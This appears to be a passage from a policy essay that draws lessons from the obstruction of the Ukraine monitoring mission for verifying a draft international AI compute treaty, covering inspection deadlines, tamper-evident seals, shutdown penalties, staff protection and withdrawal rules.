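Guards in Ukraine used escorts, document checks and long telephone calls to delay patrols without formally refusing them. An AI agreement could treat any condition not listed in its text as a refusal, and start the deadline for access when inspectors arrive. The deadline could also depend on the size of the site. For example, it could be shorter than the time the site would need to complete a tenth of a banned run. If the agreement banned runs above 10²⁶ operations, a site with 10,000 chips would have 29 days to admit inspectors, and one with 100,000 chips would have just under three.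 With a limit of 10²⁴, the larger site would have only 42 minutes, so the agreement would have to rely on sensors instead.

**Sensors that show tampering.** People in Ukraine jammed the mission's drones and blinded a camera with a laser. Data centres are easier to equip, and Scher and Thiergart expect international inspectors to install their own cameras, pointed at the chips. Harack and colleagues mention a very simple seal, glitter glue, which dries in a random pattern that is hard to copy. An inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with the seal on the next visit.

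Sensors will sometimes fail for innocent reasons, and operators often have to replace broken chips. An agreement that treated every lost signal as cheating would soon collapse. For data centres built into shipping containers, Harack and colleagues suggest an automatic reinspection whenever contact is lost for longer than an agreed number of seconds. The same rule would suit ordinary data centres, because a reinspection is a small burden on an honest operator and makes repeatedly faking failures less useful to a dishonest one.

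Commanders in Ukraine could refuse a patrol without penalty. The draft treaty's rules for declared sites are better because they set a fixed consequence for refusal. If the technical body decides that it cannot verify what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. This takes away the computing time the operator would otherwise gain by refusing, and the operator can end the penalty by letting the inspectors in.

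However, each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions, so a state could cancel the order to switch off its own chips. The agreement could instead keep the chips off unless the whole Council agreed to restart them, so that one state's veto would prolong the penalty. This would still work only if the state obeyed the order. Scher and colleagues discuss chips that outsiders could disable remotely, but they estimate that secure versions are two to five years away. Until then, other states would need to agree on sanctions in advance.

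**Protection for local staff.** The three Ukrainian employees in Russian prisons had legal immunity that their captors ignored. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and protection from retaliation, but an inspectors' interpreter or electrician who reports nothing may not qualify. An agreement could extend the same protection to every local employee by name, make it last after the job or the treaty ends, and offer relocation before a crisis. These promises would be hard to enforce against a government that chose to break them, so it would be safest to hire few local citizens for work that a prosecutor could describe as spying.

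Interviews carry a similar risk. Under the draft, a researcher's home government may oversee interviews about banned research. A researcher with an official in the room might be as guarded as the hospital staff in Ukraine who would not talk to monitors.

Russia ended the mission by objecting to the renewal of its mandate. No single party could end inspections that way under the draft treaty, because the treaty has no end date. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, remove its chip clusters from its territory or make them permanently unusable. A state planning to break out would probably ignore that duty, but ignoring it would give the other parties a clear warning.

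The draft leaves other ways to shut down the inspections. The Council adopts the budget and appoints the head of the technical body, both by consensus, so either the United States or China could leave the inspectorate without money or a leader. Two short clauses would help, one continuing last year's budget until the Council agrees on a new one and the other keeping the head in office until the Council chooses a successor.

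### Where the comparison breaks down

Data centres are fixed, need a great deal of electricity and are usually far from any fighting. Inspectors would not have to worry about mines or shelling, and they could install equipment that would not have survived on the contact line. This advantage may not last. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

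A data centre's operator would have far more control than any checkpoint guard in Ukraine, because it runs the building, the power supply and the network. The mission could fly a drone over a closed road or photograph a depot from space, but a satellite can show only how big a data centre is, not what its chips are calculating. If the inspectors' cameras depend on the operator's electricity, the operator can switch them off and call it a fault. The sensors would need their own power and a separate data link, and the operator could still cut the cable.

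Inspectors of an AI agreement can also establish less from physical evidence. Inspectors of the 1987 missile treaty had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked the same from the outside, and could do so by measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is no equivalent test to show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

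Developers can also split a training run across several data centres, and Harack and colleagues assume that they will be able to do so with little loss of efficiency. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could then do the work of one site with 100,000, and each might look harmless to the inspectors assigned to it. The mission could usually report a forbidden tank without other evidence, but AI inspectors would have to combine records from many buildings to detect such a run.

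A limit on training would also miss harmful uses of models that already exist. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, METR was measuring how much AI accelerated research at Anthropic. If running existing models can produce better ones, inspectors will need to know what the chips are doing even when nobody is training a large model. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring is much harder and may eventually become impossible.

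The main reason to expect better co-operation with AI inspectors than the mission received in Ukraine is that inspections would be reciprocal. Russia had almost nothing to lose by obstructing the mission, because no monitors worked on its territory except at two border checkpoints. The United States and China would inspect each other, so a government that closed its data centres could expect to lose access to its rival's. That threat would be strongest while both sides needed to know what the other was building. A country that believed it was about to pull far ahead might decide it could do without the inspections.
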